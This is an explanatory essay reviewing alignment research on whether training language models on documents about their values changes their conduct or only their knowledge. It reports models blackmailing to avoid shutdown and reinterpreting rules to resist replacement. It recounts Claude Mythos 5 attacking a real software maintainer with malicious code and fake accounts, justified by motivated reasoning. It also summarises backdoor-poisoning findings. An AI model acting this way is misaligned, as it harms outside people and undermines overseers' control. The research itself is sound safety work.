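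A more encouraging result is that, across many experimental models, those that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised the text and weren't merely reciting it. But these models were trained on different mixtures and amounts of documents, and a larger collection could improve both recall and conduct without either affecting the other. Better recall also doesn't always come with better conduct, since reinforcement learning improved recall but not the models' answers about their values.

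The reasoning that models wrote during the blackmail test also shows that a model can recognize that a plan may be blackmail and still carry it out. In one sample, a model called its plan "an ethical gray area" that could count as blackmail, then went ahead because shutdown would end its ability to serve its assigned goal. After training on conversations about ethical dilemmas, a model considered the same plan, also identified it as blackmail, and rejected it. The second model explained more fully why blackmail is wrong, but the more important difference is that it acted on its judgement.

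Google DeepMind measured knowledge and conduct separately in Gemini 3 Flash. To test only whether the model could recall the traits in their source text, the researchers asked abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", instead of describing situations. Another model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matched one of those traits. Midtraining on documents raised these scores much more than example conversations did. The early midtrained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

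The order of events suggests that recall is easier to teach. It doesn't prove that the early models lacked only the motive, since midtraining had often damaged their general abilities. Some traits are also nearly invisible in a single reply. A model can describe intellectual independence perfectly well and still give way whenever a user disagrees, which is why the researchers' auditing model kept up its pressure over five turns.

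### The same opinions with different choices

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* most clearly separates knowledge from conduct. Two of its models were trained on the same charter documents, but the one then given 164 demonstrations favouring profit followed the charter only 13% of the time, compared with 90% for the other.

The researchers also tested in conversation whether both models knew the charter's clauses, whether they recited it or brought it up unprompted, and whether they said they preferred following rules to making a profit. The two models did about equally well, so someone who had only chatted with them would have had no reason to prefer either as a dispatcher. The paper compares this with work at Anthropic by Qi and colleagues, who trained a model to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward, but in chat tests it looked the same as an ordinary model.

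The second model may have known the charter and not cared about it. Or the 164 profit-seeking examples may have taught it a narrow habit for crew assignments and left everything else unchanged, including a sincere-sounding preference for rules in conversation. Either way, the developer has the same practical problem, because the model's account of its own values was wrong about the one task that mattered.

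The model that quoted the charter before choosing profit was a different model, and it may have forgotten some of the rules. Researchers could test this directly by showing it the same list of crews and asking which one the charter selects. If it named the right crew and then hired the cheapest, forgetting the rules could not explain its choice.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the real maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected people outside the test. In the worst, it submitted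 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had believed this, the incident would be a case of ignorance. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation with simulated responses to the model's commands. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task from each version of the summary or asked it questions about the situation.

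With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote in more than half of runs that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs. The order seems to have affected the model's behavior more than the facts about harm did, though the experiment wasn't designed to compare the two.

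Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Asking a model a question can also prompt a thought it wouldn't have had on its own. Across the models, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Aristotle compared weak-willed people to those who are asleep or drunk, who have knowledge but aren't using it. In many of these runs, the model seems more like them than like the genie, which is fully aware of what it knows but pursues something else.

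When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its reasoning, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Another was that the clock showed 2026, although the model had been in use only since June of that year. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as the two alignment issues behind this incident and others.

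Motivated reasoning makes it harder to separate knowing from caring. As Mythos 5 continued its task, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, though no evidence supported the change. A strong enough drive to finish a task may distort what a model concludes about the situation, so that its stated knowledge changes before its values are tested.

The incident doesn't show what effect document training had. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was probably trained on documents about its constitution. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare it with a version that wasn't. The documents may have given the model its correct answers without affecting its conduct, or they may have prevented a higher rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a task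 continue, which would fit the idea that rewards for results weaken the link between prediction and conduct. However, they had no access to the details of that training and call their evidence relatively indirect.

### Telling motive from knowledge

Better conduct after document training doesn't prove that a model's motives have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can identify the right action in 50 of 100 situations and takes it in 40 of those. After training, it identifies the right action in 90 and takes it in 72. If it acts badly in all the other situations, its good conduct has risen from 40% to 72%. But it acted on its knowledge 80% of the time both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from knowing more.

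A researcher could measure this share by running each situation twice, as in the Mythos 5 replay, once with a question about the right action and once with the task itself. The researcher would then compare models trained with and without the documents, using only the situations that both answer correctly. If the model trained with the documents acts on its answers more often, the documents have changed something besides its knowledge. The published comparisons at Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't allow this calculation, because they tested recall with general questions and conduct in particular scenarios.

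Raising the cost of following the charter gives another kind of evidence. A crew's fee doesn't change what the charter requires, so a model that knows the rules when following them costs little should also know them when it costs more. Ignorance therefore can't easily explain why the Dispatch model that had seen profit-seeking examples abandoned the charter as the extra cost rose. The other model's steadiness is harder to interpret, because a fixed habit that is insensitive to cost would produce the same behavior as caring about the rules.

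The reasons a model gives for holding back can help distinguish knowing how a good AI would act from being moved to act that way. Järviniemi and colleagues tested models on 100 invented hacking exercises in simulated environments. When Claude Opus 5 held back from attacking an outsider, its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. These explanations may be inaccurate, but researchers could test them by removing the obstacles. If the explanations are accurate, Mythos 5 should then attack more often, while Opus 5 should attack about as rarely as before.

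A model that cared about not harming the maintainer would have looked for evidence of who the maintainer was before acting. It would also sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one and spared it. Mythos 5's invalid arguments all favoured continuing. Errors in both directions, or a tendency towards caution when the facts were unclear, would be better evidence of a motive than any number of correct answers about what a good AI would do.

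## Whether examples carry over to situations their authors never imagined

A model that aims to act well still has to work out how to do so in each situation. Authors can write examples of good conduct only for situations they can imagine, and a very capable AI system will face others, including some that no person could understand. How it acts in those situations depends on how it generalizes from the examples.

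### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose that ten yes-or-no features describe every situation an AI might face, such as whether someone asked for the action and whether anyone will check the result. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. Suppose also that a rule of conduct settles, for each situation, whether the AI acts or holds back. An author who writes a correct example for 1,000 of the situations leaves 24 that could go either way, so

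2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

different rules still fit every example. In any of the 24 remaining situations, half of those rules have the AI act and half have it hold back. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Writing the same 1,000 examples again in other words does nothing to reduce it.

Learners can apply examples to new situations because they find some rules more plausible than others. A child who has learned not to take a cousin's toys assumes the rule holds every day of the week. A language model's earlier training also makes it more likely to learn some rules than others, and documents can influence which ones. In one experiment, documents about cheese affected models' taste in art.

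### A choice between two successors

A future AI system might have to choose between two designs for its successor, neither of which any person can understand. Design A would be somewhat better at medical research, but the AI predicts that corrections to design A's goals would stop working within months. People could go on correcting design B's goals for years. Both designs pass every test people know how to run, and people could switch off either one.

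The AI's training text included a story in which an AI finds a security flaw in its successor and reports it. A model could learn from this to report security flaws, to report anything its developers would want to know, or to report problems that someone would discover anyway. Only the second lesson clearly helps in situations the story's writer never imagined.

A rule against building a successor that people can't switch off is more definite, but it permits both designs. Its author didn't foresee a system that people could switch off but not correct.

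An explained principle covers more situations than an example alone. The documents might explain that people need to be able to correct AI systems because nobody can yet verify that a system's values are good. The AI can work out that this reason counts against design A, which would gradually stop responding to correction, even though no document mentions such a system. It could then choose design B, or tell people what they would give up by choosing A.

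Suppose design B can predict its overseers so well that it largely determines which corrections they ask for. It isn't clear whether they would still be correcting it. People developed the idea of correction when nobody had that much control over what others wanted, so the idea may not settle the question.

These versions of the case are unfamiliar to different degrees. If the story was about a security flaw in a successor built for a hospital, and the AI found one in a successor built for a bank, only surface details would be new. Weighing medical progress against people's future control is a new kind of choice, though familiar concepts still apply to it. If the system controls what its overseers want, human concepts may not determine an answer. An experiment that changes only surface details therefore provides little evidence about the harder cases.

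### Reasons carried over better than refusals

Anthropic's experiments with example conversations give the most detailed evidence that good conduct can carry over. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% by training on transcripts in which an AI declines to misbehave, but to about 3% by training on transcripts in which it also explains its values. The weak result for refusals is surprising because those transcripts, which totalled 30 million tokens, differed from the test in little more than the details of the scenarios.

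To produce the transcripts with explanations, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when Claude wrote the responses, then removed it before training. The most effective instruction was for the AI to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and respect established rules. If it found a rule unjust, it was to object openly but leave the final decision to people.

In one published sample written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers lists its urgent repair job, an upcoming contest with a rival system and an email suggesting sabotage. It doesn't sabotage the rival, but it does little moral reasoning. In another sample, written with the instruction, an AI could falsify performance data to avoid losing an unfair comparison. It says that this would be deception and that the comparison is flawed, then decides to object through proper channels.

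Explanations may have led to the better result because they rule out many of the lessons that fit a refusal alone. A model that had learned only to ignore suggestions in emails could predict that the AI would not sabotage its rival, but it would be bad at predicting the explanation. The prediction loss would push it towards a lesson that accounts for both the refusal and the explanation.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations that looked much less like the test. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Reaching that level with transcripts that resembled the test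 took 85 million tokens, about 28 times as many. The model trained on advice also misbehaved least in a broader automated assessment.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

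The improvement seems to have come from replies that applied the constitution carefully to a particular problem; the subject of the advice was not enough on its own. Claude drafted each reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. Without that rewrite, most of the improvement disappeared. Leaving out a different step, in which Claude improved the user's question, made no clear difference.

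Even so, the advice was close to the test because both concern someone who could reach a good goal by evading oversight. The model had to handle a familiar moral problem in a new role and format. People could also easily recognise the right answer. In the choice between successors, the AI would instead have to notice a moral problem that its training conversations had not raised.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took chats in which users make harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but reinforcement learning that included these altered chats improved behaviour in the agentic test faster than reinforcement learning on the plain chats alone. This suggests that a model trained only on plain chats partly associates good conduct with their format, and that more varied examples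 can weaken the association.

### Explaining rules or adding more of them

A developer who wants a model spec to cover unforeseen situations could explain the values behind its rules or write more rules. Explaining the values could help because a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. But values may be too vague to constrain a model in a strange situation, and a longer list of rules leaves fewer gaps.

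Li and colleagues compared the approaches using three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on equal amounts of documents and demonstrations for each spec, then gave the models the agentic misalignment test.

Both longer specs improved the models' behaviour and reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this occurred.

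| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

A model taught only that it must protect company data might cite that rule as a reason to stop an employee from replacing it. That argument is harder to make if the model has also been taught that the rule exists to protect people who trust the company. Here, explanations left the model with fewer excuses, though one might have expected them to give a clever model more.

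These figures describe the models' reasoning, and subrules also made their actions safer. The test can't show which spec would work better in situations the rules don't cover, because rules against blackmail and leaks already cover most of the behavior it measures. Subrules help where an author has foreseen the problem. To compare them with explanations in unforeseen cases, researchers would need scenarios that neither the core rules nor the subrules address, but where people could still agree on the answers.

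### Rules that documents describe but no one demonstrates

Developers hope that demonstrating some of a character's traits will bring out the rest. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on some traits of a character it had already learned about, and the model also showed traits that the training had not demonstrated. Kutasov and colleagues cited this effect when planning their training on documents about the constitution. If it works for good character, developers could describe a whole constitution in documents and demonstrate only the parts they can turn into examples.

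*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested this hope with Dispatch, the crew-assignment task. The documents described all seven clauses of its charter. The later demonstrations always followed the charter but used only five of them. Models learned those five equally well with or without the documents, so the demonstrations were enough to teach them.

The documents made a difference to the other two clauses, but a limited one. They raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed them from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. If perfect compliance is 100%, the documents closed

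(53 − 19) / (100 − 19) ≈ 42%

of the gap for GLM and only about 15% for Gemma.

Many of the documents worked through cases that applied the two clauses. When the researchers replaced these cases with the same amount of general description, the gains shrank in both models, much as the charter's overall effect had shrunk without worked cases. This is a serious problem for conduct that nobody can demonstrate, because an author who can't write a demonstration can't write a worked case either.

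The researchers found a worse result with "Python 4", an invented version of the Python programming language in which, for example, every line ends with a double semicolon and "Perhaps" is a third truth value. The documents described eight rules, and the demonstrations used four of them. After training on up to 1,024 demonstrations, the models wrote correct programs more often. But to the researchers' surprise, models of every size followed the four undemonstrated rules less often than before.

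One possible explanation is that a model also learns from what demonstrations leave out. About 922 examples in the largest set were Python 4 programs, and none used the missing rules. Suppose that a programmer who followed all eight rules would use one of the missing four in only one program out of 200. The chance of finding none in 922 programs would then be

0.995⁹²² ≈ 1%

so a model could reasonably infer that the programmer doesn't follow them. The researchers had left the rules out on purpose, but the model had no way to know that. Post-training for an assistant might have a similar effect. If an assistant carries out every instruction in a million harmless examples, a model might become less inclined to object to a harmful one, even though its documents describe when it should.

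In both tasks, the authors described the undemonstrated rules at length. A situation that nobody has imagined should be harder, because no document describes what to do in it.

The tasks may also make carry-over look harder than it is for moral values. Nothing about a double semicolon suggests a third truth value, whereas someone who is honest about money is probably more honest about other things. The Dispatch charter falls somewhere in between. It is loosely egalitarian, and a concern for equal treatment would explain why, when crews are otherwise tied, the one that has waited longest goes first, but not why any remaining tie goes to the crew with the lowest registry rank.

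Researchers could explain the charter's purpose in the documents, then omit from the demonstrations some clauses that follow from that purpose and some that don't. If the models learned the clauses that follow from the purpose much better, the weak results so far would mostly apply to arbitrary rules. If they learned both kinds equally badly, explaining principles would look like a less promising way to prepare models for situations that no one can demonstrate.

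### Training data with no superintelligence in it

The problem is hardest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Roger Dearnaley argued in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) that training on examples of good AI conduct might work even for superintelligence. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to beat methods that rely on researchers' ingenuity.

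Dearnaley notes that models learn to imitate people, including their selfishness. Police and courts could probably restrain a selfish AI with human abilities, but not a superintelligent one. Post-training can make selfish behaviour rarer, but Dearnaley cites a proof that a suitable prompt can make any behaviour likely again if the model is still capable of it. He therefore proposes teaching the desired motive from the start, with a huge synthetic dataset in which AI systems always act for the good of humanity.

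A model trained on a dataset in which everyone behaved well would not learn what real people are like, and might reject them when it encountered them. In Dearnaley's version, people keep their ordinary faults, but special tags enclose everything an AI says, does or thinks. When a person acts badly, an AI narrator explains what is wrong and why. Developers would then restrict the finished model to writing inside the AI tags.

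The proposal fits the evidence that reasons matter, since it puts an explanation next to each example of bad conduct. But even with the tags, the model still learns how selfish people think, and it might draw on that knowledge when it writes as an AI, as some assistants have drawn on human characters.

The larger difficulty is that the people who write the examples can't portray a superintelligence accurately. Dearnaley acknowledges that a model trained on human text learns to predict people with IQs of 50 to 150, not people with an IQ of 1,000, because none exist. The same limit should apply to conduct, because a writer can say that a hero is superintelligent but can't make the hero's choices wiser than the writer is.

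*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* develops this objection, assuming for the sake of argument that assistants do enact personas. If reinforcement learning then makes a model superintelligent, the model has to extrapolate from an assistant of roughly human ability to a far more capable version of the same character. The model might extend the character differently than people would, and so arrive at different values from those people would reach by reflecting on what they care about.

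A commenter on *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* pointed out that people who made themselves more intelligent would have no superintelligent role model either. This is a fair point, since a lack of precedents doesn't guarantee a bad result. But those people would be extending their own values in their own way, whereas a model would need to have learned both human values and something close to the human way of extending them.

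Dearnaley says the method could perhaps work "even for ASI", but would try it first on less capable systems, while people could still contain a failure. Success with those systems would be encouraging, but applying the method to ASI would still require extrapolating from them.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

How far a model must extrapolate depends on what people need from it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), focuses on preventing "rogue" behaviour, such as sabotage, escape from human control or attempts to seize power. He calls a situation dangerous if an AI could succeed at this. Developers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train and test it in safe situations and rely on its behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

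Carlsmith divides the task into four steps:

1. Make the AI follow instructions in safe situations, using accurate judgements of whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't pretending to be aligned in order to mislead its developers about what it would do in dangerous situations.
3. Rule out other reasons why its good behaviour might break down there.
4. Give it instructions that exclude rogue behaviour.

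He finds the second step the hardest and the last comparatively easy. Document training might help with the first step by improving behaviour that people can't easily grade, and with the third by giving the model principles that still apply when its circumstances change. But an AI that was only pretending could perfectly imitate the well-behaved AI in a document.

Some new situations don't threaten an AI's learned behavior. In Carlsmith's example, an AI could press a button throughout training to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and it has learned not to. It has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but developers can check that it leaves the button alone when it meets fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If the AI isn't trying to mislead the developers, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, because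 the fans' team is only a surface detail.

Moving from safe to dangerous situations may not be like moving from one group of fans to another. Real power might affect an AI in ways that small amounts of power do not, or new options might expose a weakness that no safe test could reveal. Carlsmith therefore advises developers not to make an AI more capable and give it dangerous options at the same time, but to study the more capable version in safe situations first. Each later move into a new kind of dangerous situation is another first attempt, though earlier successes provide some evidence about how it will go.

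An advantage of documents is that a model can train on a story about an AI that has a real opportunity to seize power and turns it down, without being given one itself. This adds dangerous situations to the training text but not to the tests, and a model may still respond differently to a real opportunity than to one in a story.

The standard an AI has to meet may also be lower than critics assume. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that much of the safety could come from AIs rejecting rogue actions, even if they don't want the same future as people do. Their reasons needn't be very human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AIs actually meet. By this standard, the AI in the successor case has to recognise that it must not hide its analysis or secretly alter a design, which is a much smaller extrapolation than deciding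 what an ideal future would contain.

### Where human concepts give no answer

An AI can't settle some unfamiliar choices by avoiding obviously rogue acts. Carlsmith discusses manipulation in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but they are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A superintelligent AI could predict people's reactions far better than a parent can predict a child's. It might have to decide whether an interaction involving a million bots and a complicated data structure is manipulative, without being able to explain the interaction to anyone.

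Asking people whether an interaction is manipulative won't always help. They may not understand the question, or there may not be time to ask. The AI may also be able to predict that they would call the interaction acceptable if the question were worded one way and manipulative if it were worded another. Its choice of wording would then decide the answer, which is the kind of influence it was asking about.

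There may also be no single correct way to extend a concept to a new situation. Careful people can extend the same concept differently and still care which way an AI chooses. Carlsmith argues that an AI must be capable of the kind of reflection people would endorse and must also be disposed to use it. He worries more about the disposition because he expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability.

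Many such puzzles matter little. Someone who values life may not need to decide whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, because the features that make the case doubtful also make it less important. But Carlsmith thinks AIs could cause a catastrophe by systematically manipulating people. The problem is also urgent, since people would be relying on advanced AIs while trying to solve it.

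Documents could show an AI how to proceed in cases where their authors have no verdict to supply. Among other measures, Carlsmith recommends training on good examples of philosophical reasoning in practice, in preference to the theoretical arguments of most academic papers. In these examples, someone has to extend a concept to a new case as it arises. A story might follow an AI that notices its overseers' answer depends on how it words the question. The AI could show them both wordings, explain the effect and choose an action that the overseers could later reverse.

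That approach helps only if the AI notices that the concept doesn't cover the situation. In ethics, there is also no experiment that would show whether the AI had extended the concept well. An author can judge the reasoning in the story, but can't follow the same reasoning when it concerns a million bots.

### Models that write examples for their successors

If people can't imagine the situations a future system will face, an AI slightly less capable than that system may be able to. Each generation of models could write and select examples for the next, so that no author would have to write for a system far more capable than itself. Carlsmith makes a related argument about alignment in general: if people align one generation, it can help them align the next.

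Anthropic's advice experiment gives some reason for hope. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of test runs, to write the training conversations. After training on them, it misbehaved in about 1%. A model can therefore write better examples than its own behavior would suggest, at least when it has a constitution to compare them with and time to revise. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the more capable Claude Opus 4 partly because Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the same test.

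Mistakes can build up over many generations, however. Let eₙ be the percentage of generation n's examples that teach something wrong. Then

eₙ₊₁ = r · eₙ + d

where d is the new error that each generation adds and r measures how much of the old error carries over. Suppose that d is 1 percentage point and the first generation starts with no error. If review removes half of the inherited error each time (r = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2%. If review removes none of it (r = 1), the total reaches 10% after ten generations. If each generation amplifies what it inherits by a fifth (r = 1.2), the total reaches about 26%.

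The proposal depends on keeping r well below 1, which requires a check that doesn't share the writing model's faults. A constitution written by people can be one such check, because each generation of models can return to the original text instead of imitating the previous generation's understanding of it. Tests of conduct are another. But both checks weaken as situations become less familiar. Models would increasingly have to interpret the constitution for cases its authors never considered, and a reviewer that had learned the same mistaken interpretation as the writing model would approve the mistake.

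The preference model that filtered Anthropic's early transcripts poorly is a small example, because it shared Claude's poor sense of how to behave in those scenarios. The researchers noticed because people could recognise blackmail and sabotage in the test results. If successive models came to treat a subtle form of manipulation as good communication, people might read the documents and the test results and find nothing wrong.

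## How much data is needed as models grow

A developer who has good documents, whether people or earlier models wrote them, still has to decide how many to use. Tice and colleagues got their main result on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and documents made up about 1% of its training text. The largest models read far more text than that one did. The amount of documents they need could follow either of two simple rules:

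- A disposition needs a fixed share of the training text, so a corpus ten times as large needs ten times as many documents.
- A disposition needs a fixed number of documents, however much other text the model reads.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a 1% share is 150 billion tokens, which is more than the whole midtraining stage of Olmo 3. If 500 million tokens were enough, they would make up about 0.003% of the same corpus. Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million documents totaling about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 tokens each. At that length, a developer would need about 200 million documents to maintain a fixed 1% share, or about 680,000 if 500 million tokens were enough.

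Both rules are special cases of a more general one:

D = k · N^u · T^v

where D is the amount of documents needed, N is the number of parameters, T is the amount of other training text and k is a constant. A fixed share means that u is 0 and v is 1. A fixed number means that both are 0. A negative u would mean that larger models learn more from each document. Developers usually increase N and T together, so experiments that do the same can't separate u from v.

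### Amounts used so far

The table lists the amounts from the main studies, with the models in order of size where the developers have published it.

| Study | Model | Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% before post-training |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 8 billion | About 3,000 documents | Large gain in compassion, which faded during chat training |
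| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | 41 million tokens | Matched the effect of 40 times as many demonstrations on one model |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | 70 billion | 200 million tokens | Did not prevent wider misalignment |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | 110 billion | 190 million tokens | Charter-following of 90%, against 37% without the documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 120 billion | 300 million tokens | Harmful advice of 21%, against 49% without the documents |
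| Kutasov and colleagues | Haiku class | Over 300 million tokens | Blackmail fell from over 60% to 25% |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million tokens | Little difference on realistic tests |

Tice and colleagues used about 0.8 tokens of documents per parameter, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used about 0.002. We can't conclude from this that larger models need less, because the studies measured different things, most of them added documents to models that others had already pretrained, and few looked for the smallest amount that works. More text isn't always better, since O'Brien and colleagues got worse results beyond 300 million tokens.

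*Alignment midtraining for animals* predicts substantially larger effects in the most capable models, on the grounds that bad fine-tuning examples caused misalignment far more often in GPT-4o than in open models. This is weak support for the prediction, because GPT-4o differs from those models in more than size and the examples were not documents.

### A fixed number for trigger phrases

The best evidence for a fixed number comes from security research. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through training data and that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trying to make each one write gibberish when it saw the trigger.

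At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers also trained some models on half or twice the usual amount of text for their size, which separates the effect of N from that of T. The number of documents still determined the result. For this behaviour, u and v both seem close to zero. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted behaviour can also survive ordinary post-training, and that it grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

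The amount of data needed to teach a model a rare trigger phrase may be a poor guide to the amount needed for a broad disposition, because nothing else in the training text competes with the phrase. Suppose a model expects good conduct from an AI assistant in proportion to how often the AI systems it has read about behave well. With G documents about good AI systems and H about bad ones, that expectation is G / (G + H), so reaching 90% takes G = 9H. A corpus ten times as large contains about ten times as many documents about bad AI systems, so G has to grow in proportion and remain a fixed share of the corpus. A rare trigger phrase has no competing documents in a corpus of any size, so it only needs enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

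Some documents influence real models more than others. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents that made up 1% of the text had more influence than the ordinary writing about AI, although the filter for such writing had flagged 9.3% of the corpus. The necessary share could be small and still stay fixed as models grow. Documents about an assistant with a new name probably fall between the two cases, since few web pages mention that assistant but many describe AI assistants in general.

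Later training also affects backdoors and honesty differently. Ordinary post-training data doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it doesn't correct the backdoor response, but an assistant's honesty comes up in many conversations. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and they list how much data more complex behaviours require as an open question.

### A minimum share for facts

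In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite when they taught models facts. They mixed short biographies of invented people into web text, then tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and improved steadily only once they made up more than 30%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

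Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model's parameters can store a limited amount, and training fills them with whatever lowers the average loss most. If biographies are a small part of the text, learning them lowers the average loss very little, so a small model uses its capacity for the common patterns of web text. A larger model has room for both. The minimum share of biographies therefore falls as models grow, and the researchers found that it follows a power law.

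This result lies between the two rules. When a model and its corpus both double in size, the number of documents needed stays the same if the minimum share halves, and rises if the share falls by less than half.

A disposition might need a much smaller share of the training data than biographies do. Hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts take up a lot of capacity, whereas honesty is one pattern that helps to predict every document in which an AI is honest. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for a single skill, calculating the slope between two points, so having only one pattern to learn doesn't remove the threshold. They got better results with biographies by using fewer of them or rewriting them more compactly, so that each fact appeared more often in training. A developer with limited text might likewise do better with a few traits than with many.

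Thresholds also make experiments on small models misleading. A document set that has no effect on a small model may work well on a large one, so a developer who tests on small models to save money could discard it.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Making a disposition last may take more documents than producing it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it had after pretraining. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

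They compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. A force stretches a stiff spring only slightly and a weak one a lot. In their theory, the amount of data acts as the stiffness, so

size₁ · change₁ = size₂ · change₂

where each change measures how far further training moves the model away from that dataset. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and alignment used a separate set of 500 million, further training would disturb what the model learned from the alignment set 30,000 times as much. With 150 billion tokens, the ratio would be 100.

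If the pull back toward the pretraining data strengthens as the corpus grows, a fixed number of documents added late may not withstand it. Documents mixed in throughout pretraining are part of what the model returns to, so the pull might help preserve good behaviour. The evidence for this is thin. Tice and colleagues reported such a return in their draft, but it disappeared when they repeated the test with more data. Ji and colleagues establish only the direction of the effect and leave its exact dependence on size to later work.

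### Sweeps from 4 billion to 110 billion parameters

The most direct evidence on model size comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In its Dispatch task, AI clerks assign crews by charter or by cost. The researchers trained three Gemma 3 models and GLM-4.5-Air on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of charter documents. These totals count four passes over the same text, so 190 million tokens means 47.5 million tokens of distinct documents.

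Each cell in the table shows how often a model followed the charter after ambiguous demonstrations, then the rate for a comparison model trained on ordinary text instead of the documents.

| Tokens of documents | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% / 12% | 18% / 21% | – | – |
| 5 million | 11% / 10% | 39% / 29% | 48% / 40% | – |
| 19–20 million | – | 49% / 18% | 46% / 32% | 84% / 53% |
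| 50 million | 12% / 9% | 65% / 22% | 62% / 26% | – |
| 190 million | – | – | 75% / 43% | 90% / 37% |
| 1 billion | – | – | – | 89% / not tested |

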